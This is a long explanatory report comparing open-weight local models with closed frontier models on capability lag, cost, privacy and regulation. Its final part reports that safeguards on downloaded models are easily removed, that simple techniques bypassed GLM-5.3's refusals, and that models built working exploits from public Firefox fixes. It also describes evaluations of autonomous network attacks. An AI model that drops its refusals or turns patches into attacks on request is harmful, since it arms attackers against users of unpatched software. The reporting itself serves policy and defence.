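A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar tasks, without improving it as much for other work. This is easier when the benchmark's questions are public. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks compared when closed and open-weight models first passed a series of scores. The best open-weight models were about 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

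The private tests may exaggerate the gap somewhat. Testers who want to keep questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup can lower the score. Several of the tests were also only partly private. But Epoch AI also cites weaker results on private benchmarks as a reason its four-month figure may be too low.

The analysis didn't separate models that fit on personal machines from larger ones. Epoch AI thinks small open-weight models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, so their lag could grow at least as much on private tests. If it nearly doubled too, the estimate of seven to twelve months for Qwen3.8 27B would become roughly one to two years. That range is illustrative and hasn't been measured, but it is a reasonable allowance for someone whose work doesn't resemble a benchmark.

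#### Uneven abilities

Two models with the same overall score can have very different strengths. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) compared Qwen3.5 27B with GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort. Both scored 42 overall. Qwen scored higher on agentic tasks, 55 to 46, but lower on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, −42 to −10. A larger model in the same family, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30 on the same test, which also suggests that factual knowledge is the first ability to decline as models get smaller.

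Small models can also do much worse on long tasks than their overall scores suggest. Epoch AI's *Qwen 3.5 Flash (hosted 35B-A3B)* gives the model an ECI of 144, close to the frontier of March 2025. On Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, Qwen 3.5 Flash ended with $463 and the best model tested with $16,843.

An eight-point gap on the ECI may also mean a large difference in the length of tasks a model can handle. When Epoch AI launched the index, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. If that relationship still held, a model eight points behind would manage tasks about a third as long.

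#### Weaker tools

People who use an agent depend on the surrounding software as well as the model. Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their own tests. They explained that Anthropic had built better products around its model and that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to real work. Scores were also an imperfect guide when comparing closed models, as GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.5 on the same tests but was no better to use.

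A local user can choose and improve the agent software, so this part of the gap isn't permanent. But the benchmark lag includes neither this part nor the time the user spends on setup.

#### Unreleased models

All these estimates use release dates, so they leave out the time companies have stronger models before the public does. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training the model behind Fable 5 in mid-February 2026, 114 days passed before its release. Ergo matched Fable 5's level 175 days after that release, so under this assumption it was about nine and a half months behind what Anthropic had internally. This additional lag matters to someone asking how far open-weight models trail the most advanced AI in existence, but not to a customer choosing between available models.

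### One developer's experience

Ellis's account of using local Qwen models in a small software company shows how these differences affect ordinary work. It is one person's experience, from June 2026, before Qwen3.8 came out. Ellis ran the models on an NVIDIA RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card with more memory than a gaming GPU, so the models didn't need the heaviest compression.

The card paid for itself in two or three months because it suited a specific task in the business. Even so, Ellis did not trust the local model to work unsupervised, and Claude and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, still did most of the company's work.

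The difference had looked smaller on benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real problems in open-source Python projects, Qwen3.6 27B scored 77.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%. Qwen failed on 22.8% of the problems and Opus on 11.4%, so a person using Qwen would have twice as many failures to find and correct, although some people described it as only about 12% behind. Ellis also points out that most code in these Python projects does one thing at a time, while the company writes distributed systems in Go, where many processes run at once.

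### What local models can do now

The table matches each local model, one that fits on a single gaming GPU, with past frontier models. The local models' scores all come from hosted versions, so a compressed copy may do slightly worse.

| Task | Local model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Broad mix of tests | Qwen3.8 27B | Between GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
| Graduate-level science questions | Qwen3.5 27B, 86% | GPT-5, 85% (August 2025) |
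| Agentic tasks | Qwen3.5 27B, 55 | GPT-5 at medium effort, 46 |
| Difficult command-line tasks | Gemma 4 31B, 36% | GPT-5 at low effort, 27% |
| Factual knowledge without search | Qwen3.5 27B, −42 | GPT-5 at medium effort, −10 |

A good local model now performs about as well as GPT-5, the frontier model of August 2025, on science questions and on short coding or command-line tasks with a clear way to check the result. The newest local models probably do better, since Qwen3.8 27B has a higher overall score than the Qwen3.5 and Gemma models in the table. Someone who was satisfied with GPT-5 for these tasks could reasonably expect to be satisfied with a local model, if their machine can run the model's reasoning fast enough.

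Local models are still worse than GPT-5 at recalling facts, so they need documents or a search tool for questions where accuracy matters. There is no good evidence that they match any recent frontier model on work that runs for hours without supervision. For that kind of work, a trial on the user's own tasks is a better guide to performance than any of the lags above.

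## Choosing between local hardware, rented servers and a provider's service

Qwen3.8 27B fits on a gaming GPU, but people can also use it without buying a machine. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosting companies, lists 23 hosts that run the model and charge by the token. Because the model is the same, comparing their prices with the cost of a local machine avoids the usual problem of comparing models of different ability.

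### Why a shared server costs less per token

A local machine reads its weights for only one user. A server collects requests from many users into a batch, reads each layer's weights once and applies them to the newest token of every request. It can't share the KV cache in the same way, because each user has a different conversation. With B users in a dense model, the data read per token is

weights ÷ B + one user's cache.

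Qwen3.8 27B's weights take 13.5 GB at 4 bits each. *Day 14｜Qwen3.8-27B 與 Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 加碼實測* (ivanusto, 2026) reports that 16 of the model's 64 layers use full attention and the rest use linear attention. If each full-attention layer stores 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers, a common arrangement, the 16-bit cache takes 65,536 bytes per token of context. The table leaves out the linear layers' small fixed-size memories.

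| Context per user | Read per token, 1 user | 8 users | 32 users | Saving with 32 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 14.2 GB | 2.3 GB | 1.1 GB | 13-fold |
| 50,000 tokens | 16.8 GB | 5.0 GB | 3.7 GB | 4.5-fold |
| 200,000 tokens | 26.6 GB | 14.8 GB | 13.5 GB | 2-fold |

Long contexts remove most of the advantage of sharing weights among users, because the users' combined caches become larger than the weights. Efficient attention therefore helps a host more than a single user. If all 64 layers had full attention, a model with a context of 50,000 tokens would have to read 26.6 GB per token for one user and 13.5 GB per token with 32 users. The hybrid design cuts the first figure by a factor of 1.6 and the second by a factor of 3.7.

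The saving also stops growing once arithmetic becomes the limit. Each user adds two operations per weight, and a byte holds two 4-bit weights, so each user adds four operations per byte. An NVIDIA H200 can do about 206 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so it reaches the limit at around 50 users.

Batching also increases output on a small scale. Voltgrid News reports tests of Qwen3.8 27B by StorageReview, a hardware review site, on Dell's 64 GB desktop, which uses the same GB10 chip as NVIDIA's DGX Spark. With prompts of 8,192 tokens, the desktop produced 11.0 tokens per second for one request and a total of 35.3 for eight. The total for eight is 3.2 times the output for one, about half what the formula predicts, probably because every prompt still needs its own prefill. Each of the eight users would get only 4.4 tokens per second.

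### A break-even calculation

Dell's 64 GB machine costs $4,999, according to Funk's *NVIDIA DGX Spark 64 GB Reduces Memory to Stem RAM Price Increases* (2026). This estimate assumes that it lasts three years and draws 200 watts. The average draw may well be lower, since 200 watts is close to the peak of 198 watts that Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026) reports for a similar desktop. At an assumed $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, electricity costs 4 cents an hour.

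Hosts charge between $0.45 and $3.20 per million output tokens for Qwen3.8 27B. Weighting what customers actually pay by each host's share of the traffic gives about $2.08 for output and $0.07 for input, which is low because hosts discount prompts they have already cached. StorageReview's test used eight prompt tokens for every output token, so a million output tokens with their prompts would cost

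$2.08 + 8 × $0.07 = $2.64.

At 11.0 tokens per second, the Dell produces 39,600 output tokens an hour. A host would charge about 10.5 cents for them, so after electricity the owner saves 6.5 cents an hour. The machine would have to run continuously for almost nine years before the savings covered its price.

The result depends heavily on speed and hours of use. Ivanov (2026), in *Does the code compile?*, measured 31 tokens per second running the same model on a 128 GB machine with the same chip. Reading an 18 GB file for every token would limit that machine to about 15 tokens per second, so the software was probably using speculative decoding. Ivanov's prompts were short, so the table compares the cost at that speed with the provider's output price alone. Each figure is the cost of a million output tokens, including the purchase price.

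| Use of the machine | 1 hour a day | 8 hours a day | 24 hours a day | From a host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One request, 11.0 tokens/s | $116 | $15.42 | $5.81 | $2.64 |
| One request, 31 tokens/s | $41 | $5.47 | $2.06 | $2.08 |
| Eight requests, 35.3 tokens/s | $36 | $4.81 | $1.81 | $2.64 |

The local machine is clearly the better choice only in the bottom row, and only if it handles eight requests at once for more than about 15 hours a day. A small company that processes documents all night could keep it that busy, but one person chatting with a model could not. Hosts also charge less for work that can wait. Doubleword's *Models & Pricing* lists Qwen3.8 27B at $3.00 per million output tokens for an immediate answer and $1.50 for one within 24 hours.

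For someone who already owns a suitable computer, the only additional cost is electricity. At 11.0 tokens per second, that is $1.01 per million tokens, which is less than the average host charges but more than the cheapest host's total of about $0.93 for the same work.

#### When the alternative is a more expensive model

Ellis's workstation card paid for itself in two or three months, which seems to contradict these figures, but it may have replaced a more expensive service. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $20 per million output tokens, twice the price that Willison gives for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Qwen on the Dell could do work that would otherwise go to Opus, then at 35.3 tokens per second the machine would earn back its price in 83 days of continuous use, even without counting the savings on prompts. But most of that saving comes from switching to a cheaper model, and a hosted copy of Qwen would provide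 it without the need to buy a machine.

Ellis puts the top coding subscriptions at about $200 a month, or $7,200 over three years. The Dell would cost about $5,350 over the same period if used eight hours a day. It is cheaper, but the subscription provides a much stronger model, and Ellis thinks companies sell these plans below cost. Businesses that pay by the token have more to gain from local hardware. Ellis cites Uber, which capped spending at $1,500 a month per developer for each tool.

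### Falling service prices and rising device prices

A three-year calculation assumes that a host's price will stay the same, which is unlikely. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research by Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on GPQA-Diamond cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents per question.

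Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, by a factor of 75 a year, and the rate slows to a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. In the table's best case, where the Dell serves eight requests around the clock for three years, its output would be worth about $8,800 at today's prices. If prices fell steadily at even the slower rate, the output would be worth about $1,900, and electricity would cost more than half of that.

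This calculation is somewhat unfair to local hardware. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that can reach a given score, and some of the fall in price comes from better small models, which an owner can download too. For example, replacing Qwen3.8 27B with Qwen4 35B-A3B should make the same machine generate text much faster, with about the same benchmark scores. The price of using a particular model may also fall more slowly than the price of matching its score. Falling prices are still a good reason to try a hosted copy of a model for a few months before buying a machine to run it.

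Device prices, by contrast, have risen during 2026 because of a shortage of memory chips. NVIDIA's *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement* (2026) raised the price of the 128 GB DGX Spark from $3,999 to $4,699, citing memory supply. By October it cost $6,995, according to Funk, and NVIDIA's partners had begun selling 64 GB versions for buyers who couldn't pay that much. At $6,995, the monthly cost of a DGX Spark rises from the $163 that Ha and colleagues calculated to about $227.

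The increase varies by platform. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) compares prices in the makers' American stores on November 28. A 128 GB machine started at $3,499.99 with AMD's Strix Halo chip and $5,999.99 with NVIDIA's RTX Spark. The cheapest GB10 machine of that size in stock cost $7,901.

Hosts also pay more for memory. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, reports that the increase for NVIDIA's largest customers will take effect early in 2027. This increase is far smaller than the 75% rise in the DGX Spark's price since launch, and a host can spread the cost over many users.

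### Renting servers for an open-weight model

Anyone can rent servers to run an open-weight model that is too large for a personal machine. Kimi K3, for example, has 1,400 GB of 4-bit weights. Its model card lists a Dell server with NVIDIA B300 chips as compatible, and eight of those chips have 2,304 GB of memory, so one server can hold the weights. But Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more accelerator chips, according to SemiAnalysis's page on the model.

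Batching probably explains much of the difference. If K3 chose its 16 of 896 experts for each token at random, a batch of eight tokens would need 7.5 times as many experts as a single token, so batching would save almost nothing. A batch of 64 would need 38 times as many, and a batch of 1,000 would need all 896, or 56 times as many. A large mixture of experts is therefore cheap to run only with hundreds of simultaneous requests, whose caches need a lot of extra memory.

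Renting 64 chips makes sense only for an organisation with enough demand to keep them busy. They would cost $128 an hour, or about $93,000 a month, at the $2 per GPU-hour that DeepSeek used for its older H800 chips. That rate is probably too low for B300s. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for K3. If its charge for prompts is left out, the rented servers would have to produce about 2,400 output tokens per second, day and night, to match that price.

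Smaller users can pay independent hosts by the token to run open-weight models. Doubleword charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same as Moonshot AI, and half that if the user can wait up to 24 hours for answers.

#### Privacy

An organisation that runs K3 on rented servers controls the software and the logs, and its prompts never reach Moonshot AI, though they do leave its premises. The company that owns the servers has physical control of them and could in principle read their memory, and a court could order it to hand over data. A host that charges by the token also runs the software, so the user depends on the host's promises about what it stores.

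Some hosts reduce this risk with trusted execution environments (TEEs), which use processor features to encrypt data in memory and prove to the user which software is running. Lee (2026), in *Here's how anyone can easily use private, open weight models*, recommends one such service, Maple AI, which offers Kimi K3.1 Pro and other open-weight models. Lee writes that Maple can't spy on conversations. A TEE gives stronger protection than a written policy, but it depends on the chip maker's security and on Maple having set up the system correctly. It doesn't cover what an agent sends elsewhere, such as web searches.

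#### Independence

When a model's weights are published, another host can run the same weights if the user's current host raises its price or closes, and nobody can withdraw a copy the user has already downloaded. But hosts differ in speed and reliability. OpenRouter's figures for Qwen3.8 27B range from 16 to 902 tokens per second, and one host was available only 82% of the time. Hosts may also compress the weights differently, so a new host needs testing.

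The user still depends on the developer for future versions and for permission to use the current one. Moonshot AI releases K3 under its own licence rather than a standard open-source one, so a business needs to check the terms. The Interconnects newsletter article *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that Chinese developers of open-weight models will run into funding difficulties, possibly before the end of 2026, and that their progress will slow within three to nine months. If that happens, existing models will keep working but fall further behind.

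### Splitting work between local and remote models

Users don't have to choose one option for everything. A program can try a local model first, check its answer and send the request to a remote model only if the check fails. The average cost per request is then

local cost + share of failures × remote cost.

Suppose a local attempt costs 1 cent in electricity, a remote one costs 10 cents, and tasks that fail locally are sent to the remote model. If the local model succeeds 70% of the time, the average cost per task is 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4 cents. If it succeeds only 10% of the time, the average is 10 cents, so trying locally first saves no money and adds a delay.

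Programming suits this method because tests can check the answer automatically. Ivanov gave five local models six short tasks in different programming languages and ran each task five times. Qwen3.8 27B passed the hidden tests in 28 of 30 attempts, taking 57 seconds on average when it succeeded, so a program using those tests would have sent only the two failed attempts to a remote model. The tasks were small and self-contained, and the model would fail more often on larger ones.

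One trial isn't enough to decide which tasks a local model can handle. In Ivanov's first run, gpt-oss-120b passed all six tasks and looked like the best model. But over five runs, it passed the Go task, the only one about concurrency, just once.

Many requests have no automatic check. A local model's summary of a contract can leave out an important clause with no sign of failure, so a program that relies on the model's own confidence may keep bad answers. Another approach is to split a single job between the local and remote models. In *Minions* (2025), Narayan, Biderman and colleagues had a remote model break questions about long documents into small steps, which a local model carried out on short pieces of the text. This cut the remote cost 5.7-fold and kept 97.9% of the remote model's performance. When the two models simply chatted, the cost fell 30-fold, but they kept only 87% of the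 performance. The study used models that are now old, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current ones.

Apple built a similar split into Apple Intelligence, the set of AI features it introduced in 2024. A small model on the device handles simple requests, and harder ones go to Apple's Private Cloud Compute servers, which Apple designed to process a request without keeping the data.

A program that splits requests by difficulty will send hard questions to the remote service even when they are confidential. A user with sensitive material should therefore sort requests by content first, then by difficulty.

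### Reasons other than price

For most individuals, the case for local hardware rests on something other than cost per token.

**Privacy.** Ellis has business customers with strict rules about data, and even a cheap hosted copy of Qwen might be unacceptable to them because the host would receive their prompts. Even when the model runs locally, other software can send data elsewhere. For example, Microsoft's guide to running Qwen3.8 27B as a coding agent on a Lenovo laptop describes a setup that sends performance data to Azure Monitor, Microsoft's cloud monitoring service.

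**Offline use.** Unlike a hosted service, a local model works without an internet connection, for example on a plane, at a remote site or during an outage. A small model on an ordinary laptop may be good enough.

Local models avoid network delay and any queue at the host, which can help with very short requests such as completing a line of code. For longer requests, a remote service is usually faster. Of the 23 hosts on OpenRouter, 16 typically began answering Qwen3.8 27B requests within two seconds, and 20 generated text faster than the 31 tokens per second that Ivanov measured.

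**Freedom from a provider's changes.** A provider can raise prices, set new limits or retire a model that its customers have built their work around. Ellis describes how GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, offered 1,500 requests a month for $39, then switched to charging by the token, which caused a large backlash. A downloaded model keeps behaving the same way as long as its owner keeps the same file, software and settings. For a business that has spent months testing a model on one task, that stability can be worth more than the price difference of a few cents an hour between local and hosted tokens.

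## What local models change for safeguards and regulation

A company that sells access to a model can read requests, block some of them and close a customer's account. No outside party can do this when the model runs on the customer's own machine. But the strongest open-weight models are too large for most personal machines, so they usually run on servers, where someone other than the user still has some control.

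### Who can intervene in each setting

| | Provider's service | Open-weight model on rented servers | Model on a personal machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor use | The provider | The host, if it runs the software | Only the owner |
| Refuse a customer | The provider | Each host, though another may accept the customer | Nobody, once the customer has the file |
| Correct a fault | The provider, for everyone at once | Each host, for its own copy | The owner, by installing a new version |
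| Withdraw the model | The provider | Each host, from its own service | Nobody |

On rented servers, the host's control depends on what the user rents. A host that charges by the token runs the software itself, so it can filter prompts. A company that rents out whole servers usually knows only who is paying and how busy the chips are. A host that encrypts conversations in a trusted execution environment can't read prompts either, which protects confidential work but makes misuse harder to detect.

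A model trained to refuse harmful requests keeps that training after download, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. AISI's hacking tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro met little resistance. V4-Pro refused a few tasks but complied when asked again.

Zhipu AI (Z.ai outside China) added more protection to GLM-5.3, announced in August 2026. Baptista and Chen report that the company screens risky requests, monitors the model's work and trains the model to reject malicious tasks. Someone who runs a downloaded copy can leave out the screening and monitoring. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, while the same techniques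 failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells a competing closed model, but AISI's experience with GLM-5.2 makes their result plausible.

### What government tests have found

The most detailed government results on open-weight models concern hacking. One of AISI's tests simulates a company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. In a joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI, the American testing centre, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, while Kimi K3 completed 17 and GLM-5.2 completed 11, according to TechInformed. The agencies concluded that K3 was "capable of autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" when someone directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

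The later steps are harder, so the step counts understate how far K3 is behind the American models. The simulated network also has no staff responding to the attack, so the result doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-defended company.

Results on safeguards are less consistent. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help develop attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, though it seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models. SaferAI, a non-profit, found that the model refused none of the hacking or biology tasks in its evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI's wording implies that the model blocked some biology questions, so the choice of questions probably explains part of the difference.

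Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

Open-weight models also make attempts cheaper. In AISI's network test, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the weakest of these models, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

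### GLM-5.3 and published security fixes

Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. During that interval, called the patch gap, anyone can study the fix, work out what flaw it repairs and attack people who still have the old version. Developing such an attack used to take scarce expertise and often several weeks.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use public security fixes to develop browser attacks on its own (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). Given only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out, the model produced a working attack on all six versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack took up to 48 hours and about $1,000 of computing. Opening a web page would have been enough to expose files on a user's computer.

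The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including building a realistic offline environment. It spent about the same on Google's Chrome without a successful attack, though better prompts or a stronger model might change that. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Firefox's maker, Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

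The experiment also tested the hosts' safeguards. The researchers described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved like attackers, and none of the hosts, including Zhipu AI, intervened. The hosts could have monitored the work and refused service. They can therefore limit misuse on rented servers only if they look for it, and a rule requiring this could have some effect even after the weights were public.

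Personal machines matter less here because GLM-5.3 is so large. Its 744 billion parameters take up about 420 GB at 4.5 bits each, so a 128 GB machine can run it only if the software reads experts from disk. The best speed that the Colibrì project lists for the equally large GLM-5.2 on such a machine is 1.83 tokens per second, or about 316,000 tokens in 48 hours. At the price AISI estimated for GLM-5.2, $1,000 would pay for about two billion tokens. Most of those would be context that the model rereads at each step, but the gap is still very large. An attacker would need a server or several powerful machines, and noze's *GLM-5.3* notes that compressed versions bring the model within reach of a laboratory's hardware.

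### Does the capability lag give society time to prepare?

AISI argues that the lag between closed and open-weight models gives defenders time to prepare. Closed models reach dangerous capabilities first, and their developers can control who has access. Defenders can use these models to find and fix weaknesses before the same capabilities become available without safeguards.

The length of this period depends on the skill. AISI put the lag in hacking at 4 to 7 months, but the gap may already have closed for some narrower skills. According to Zhipu AI's own figures, reported in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a test of finding flaws (84.5% to 83.8%) but much lower on a test of building attacks (54.4% to 78.0%).

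Patch-gap attacks are one example of how much time defenders get. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited access to selected defenders. On June 8, *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reported that Mythos Preview had built working attacks from 8 of 18 published Firefox fixes. Zhipu AI announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Defenders therefore had between four and five months from the Mythos announcement to the end of that two-week delay, but less than three months from the detailed June report.

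Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used this time to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, as Fasano and colleagues report. Mozilla moved its smaller Firefox updates from monthly to roughly weekly, and Chrome now updates weekly too. But Epoch AI's attacks took at most two days, so even weekly updates left enough time to attack each version.

Finding more flaws can also make the patch gap more dangerous, because each published fix shows attackers where to look. The head start helps most when companies also deliver fixes faster. Xiao and colleagues estimate that a well-managed organisation takes seven days to offer a Windows update to 90% of its computers and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Medical devices and industrial equipment often wait much longer for updates.

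A shorter lag would leave less time to install fixes. That time is the lag minus the time needed to notice the new capability and write the fixes. If noticing and writing take six weeks each, a five-month lag leaves about two months for installation, and a three-month lag leaves almost none. Zhipu AI's two-week delay before publishing the weights was shorter than the 19 days that Firefox fixes in Anthropic's study typically waited before release.

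Models that fit on a gaming GPU lag further behind the frontier than the largest open-weight models do, so there is a second period to prepare after a dangerous model is published and before ordinary personal computers can run one with similar skills. This period may be longer than general benchmarks suggest, because small models do worse on long tasks. Until it ends, anyone who wants the capability has to find a host, rent servers or buy expensive hardware, which gives others a chance to notice. Nobody has measured how far models of this size lag in hacking, and that measurement would be more useful for regulating local models than another estimate for the largest ones.

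All of this evidence concerns hacking, and AISI warns against applying it to other skills. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but preparing for a biological threat could mean developing vaccines or new equipment, and even a lag of a year might be too short for that.

### How the law treats open weights

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places fewer duties on developers of open-source models. They don't have to write the technical documentation that regulators and business customers can demand for a closed model, though they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if they publish the weights.

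To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and use a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences with limits such as a maximum number of users. According to noze, GLM-5.3's licence has a restriction tied to a threshold of 10 billion, which doesn't affect an ordinary Italian company, and a condition that depends on a review by the developer. That licence may therefore not qualify, but the standard MIT licence on the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash should.

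The Act places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes. Under the guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing safeguards takes far less, so the Act's rules for model developers wouldn't normally apply to someone who removes them. Other laws still cover any crime committed with the modified model.

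California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish safety information and report critical incidents. It doesn't exempt open-weight models. At the federal level, the National Institute of Standards and Technology can issue guidelines for testing models but can't make them binding, as Just Security points out.

American export law generally doesn't cover information that is already public. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would have restricted exports of closed weights for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted published weights. Its purpose was to keep weights from rivals, which it couldn't do once anyone could download them. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

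### Why training compute is a weak measure of capability

Compute thresholds are attractive because a developer can calculate the number before training starts. Leaving out attention, using a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Training takes about three times as many because the software must also calculate how to adjust each weight:

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

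The table shows how many tokens each model would need to reach the two thresholds.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens to reach 10²⁵ | Tokens to reach 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 128 trillion | 1,280 trillion |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 62 trillion | 620 trillion |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 16 trillion | 160 trillion |

Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If trained on that many tokens, Kimi K3 would exceed the European threshold but not the Californian one, and the other two models would exceed neither. These estimates are rough because later stages of training add operations, but they suggest that the thresholds leave out most models that fit on a personal machine, even though the best of these have general scores close to those of frontier models from several months to a year earlier.

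Efficient designs further reduce the number of training operations. Kimi K3 uses only some of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. If it used all of them, training would reach 10²⁶ operations after 6 trillion tokens. Efficient attention also reduces the count for long texts. In the earlier GLM-4.7 example, a hybrid with three linear layers for each full-attention layer needed 42% as many operations as the original at 100,000 tokens. A developer could train it on more than twice as much text of that length before reaching the same threshold.

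Distillation also weakens the link between a model's training compute and its abilities. A small model can be trained with little compute because it learns from a much larger model that took far more to train. Counting only the operations in the small model's own training run leaves out most of the compute behind its abilities.

Anthropic's figures on the training of its models, which Kaplan shared in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), show the same problem at the frontier. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new records, and Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. California's threshold would therefore leave out some of the year's most capable models.

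Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, also drew this conclusion. The Chinese-language news article *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that Anthropic called a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point when it supported SB 53, but has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That makes the proposal more credible, but the new threshold would also need to be lowered as methods improve.

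People disagree about how much this matters for international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. In the online discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the figures "really bad news" for such plans, because groups of chips too small to monitor might soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train and that newer methods are about three times as efficient, so matching it would still take about 10²⁶. Even on this estimate, the same limit permits a training run three times as strong as before, so monitoring would gradually have to cover smaller groups of chips.

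Kaplan instead proposes combining tests of what finished models can do, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and measurements of how much AI contributes to developing new systems. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal work. Capability tests would suit local models better than a compute threshold, because evaluators can run the same test on a 27-billion-parameter model as on a larger one. But they need to test an open-weight model before release and with its safeguards removed, since some users will run it that way.

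### What chip controls can still do

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced data-centre chips to China. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's new AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, argued in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China lacks the chips and data for a competitive frontier model. Chinese open-weight models have nevertheless stayed within months of the frontier. The controls may still have widened the gap, which might have been smaller without them.

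Chips remain important after training because the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, need data centres to run. Chip controls can therefore limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve and how many experiments it can run. They have much less effect on who uses the finished model, because anyone elsewhere with suitable chips can download it.

Chip controls would be much harder to apply to models on personal machines. A rule that stopped people from running Qwen3.8 27B would have to cover gaming cards and high-end laptops, which millions of people buy for other reasons. It also wouldn't affect machines people already own.

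Distillation can partly make up for a chip shortage, because a developer can train a model on the answers of a stronger one that someone else paid to build. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be why K3 does poorly on the hardest hacking tasks. If so, distillation transfers some skills much better than others, and chips would still matter for the rest. But K3's developer may instead have trained it less on hacking.

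### The dispute over open release

Zhipu AI argues that advanced defensive tools should be available to open-source developers and small security teams, not only to customers approved by a few closed-model companies. In support, it has published a list of 2,436 weaknesses across 269 open-source projects. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that closed-model companies restrict access to their strongest hacking models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may not qualify or have time to apply.

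AISI warns about the risks but also describes substantial benefits, including privacy, protection from a provider's changes, and the freedom to adapt a model to particular tasks. Researchers also need a model's weights for some safety work, including AISI's own. For example, the experiments that traced how Qwen3.5 looks up an item in its context would have been impossible through a chat service.

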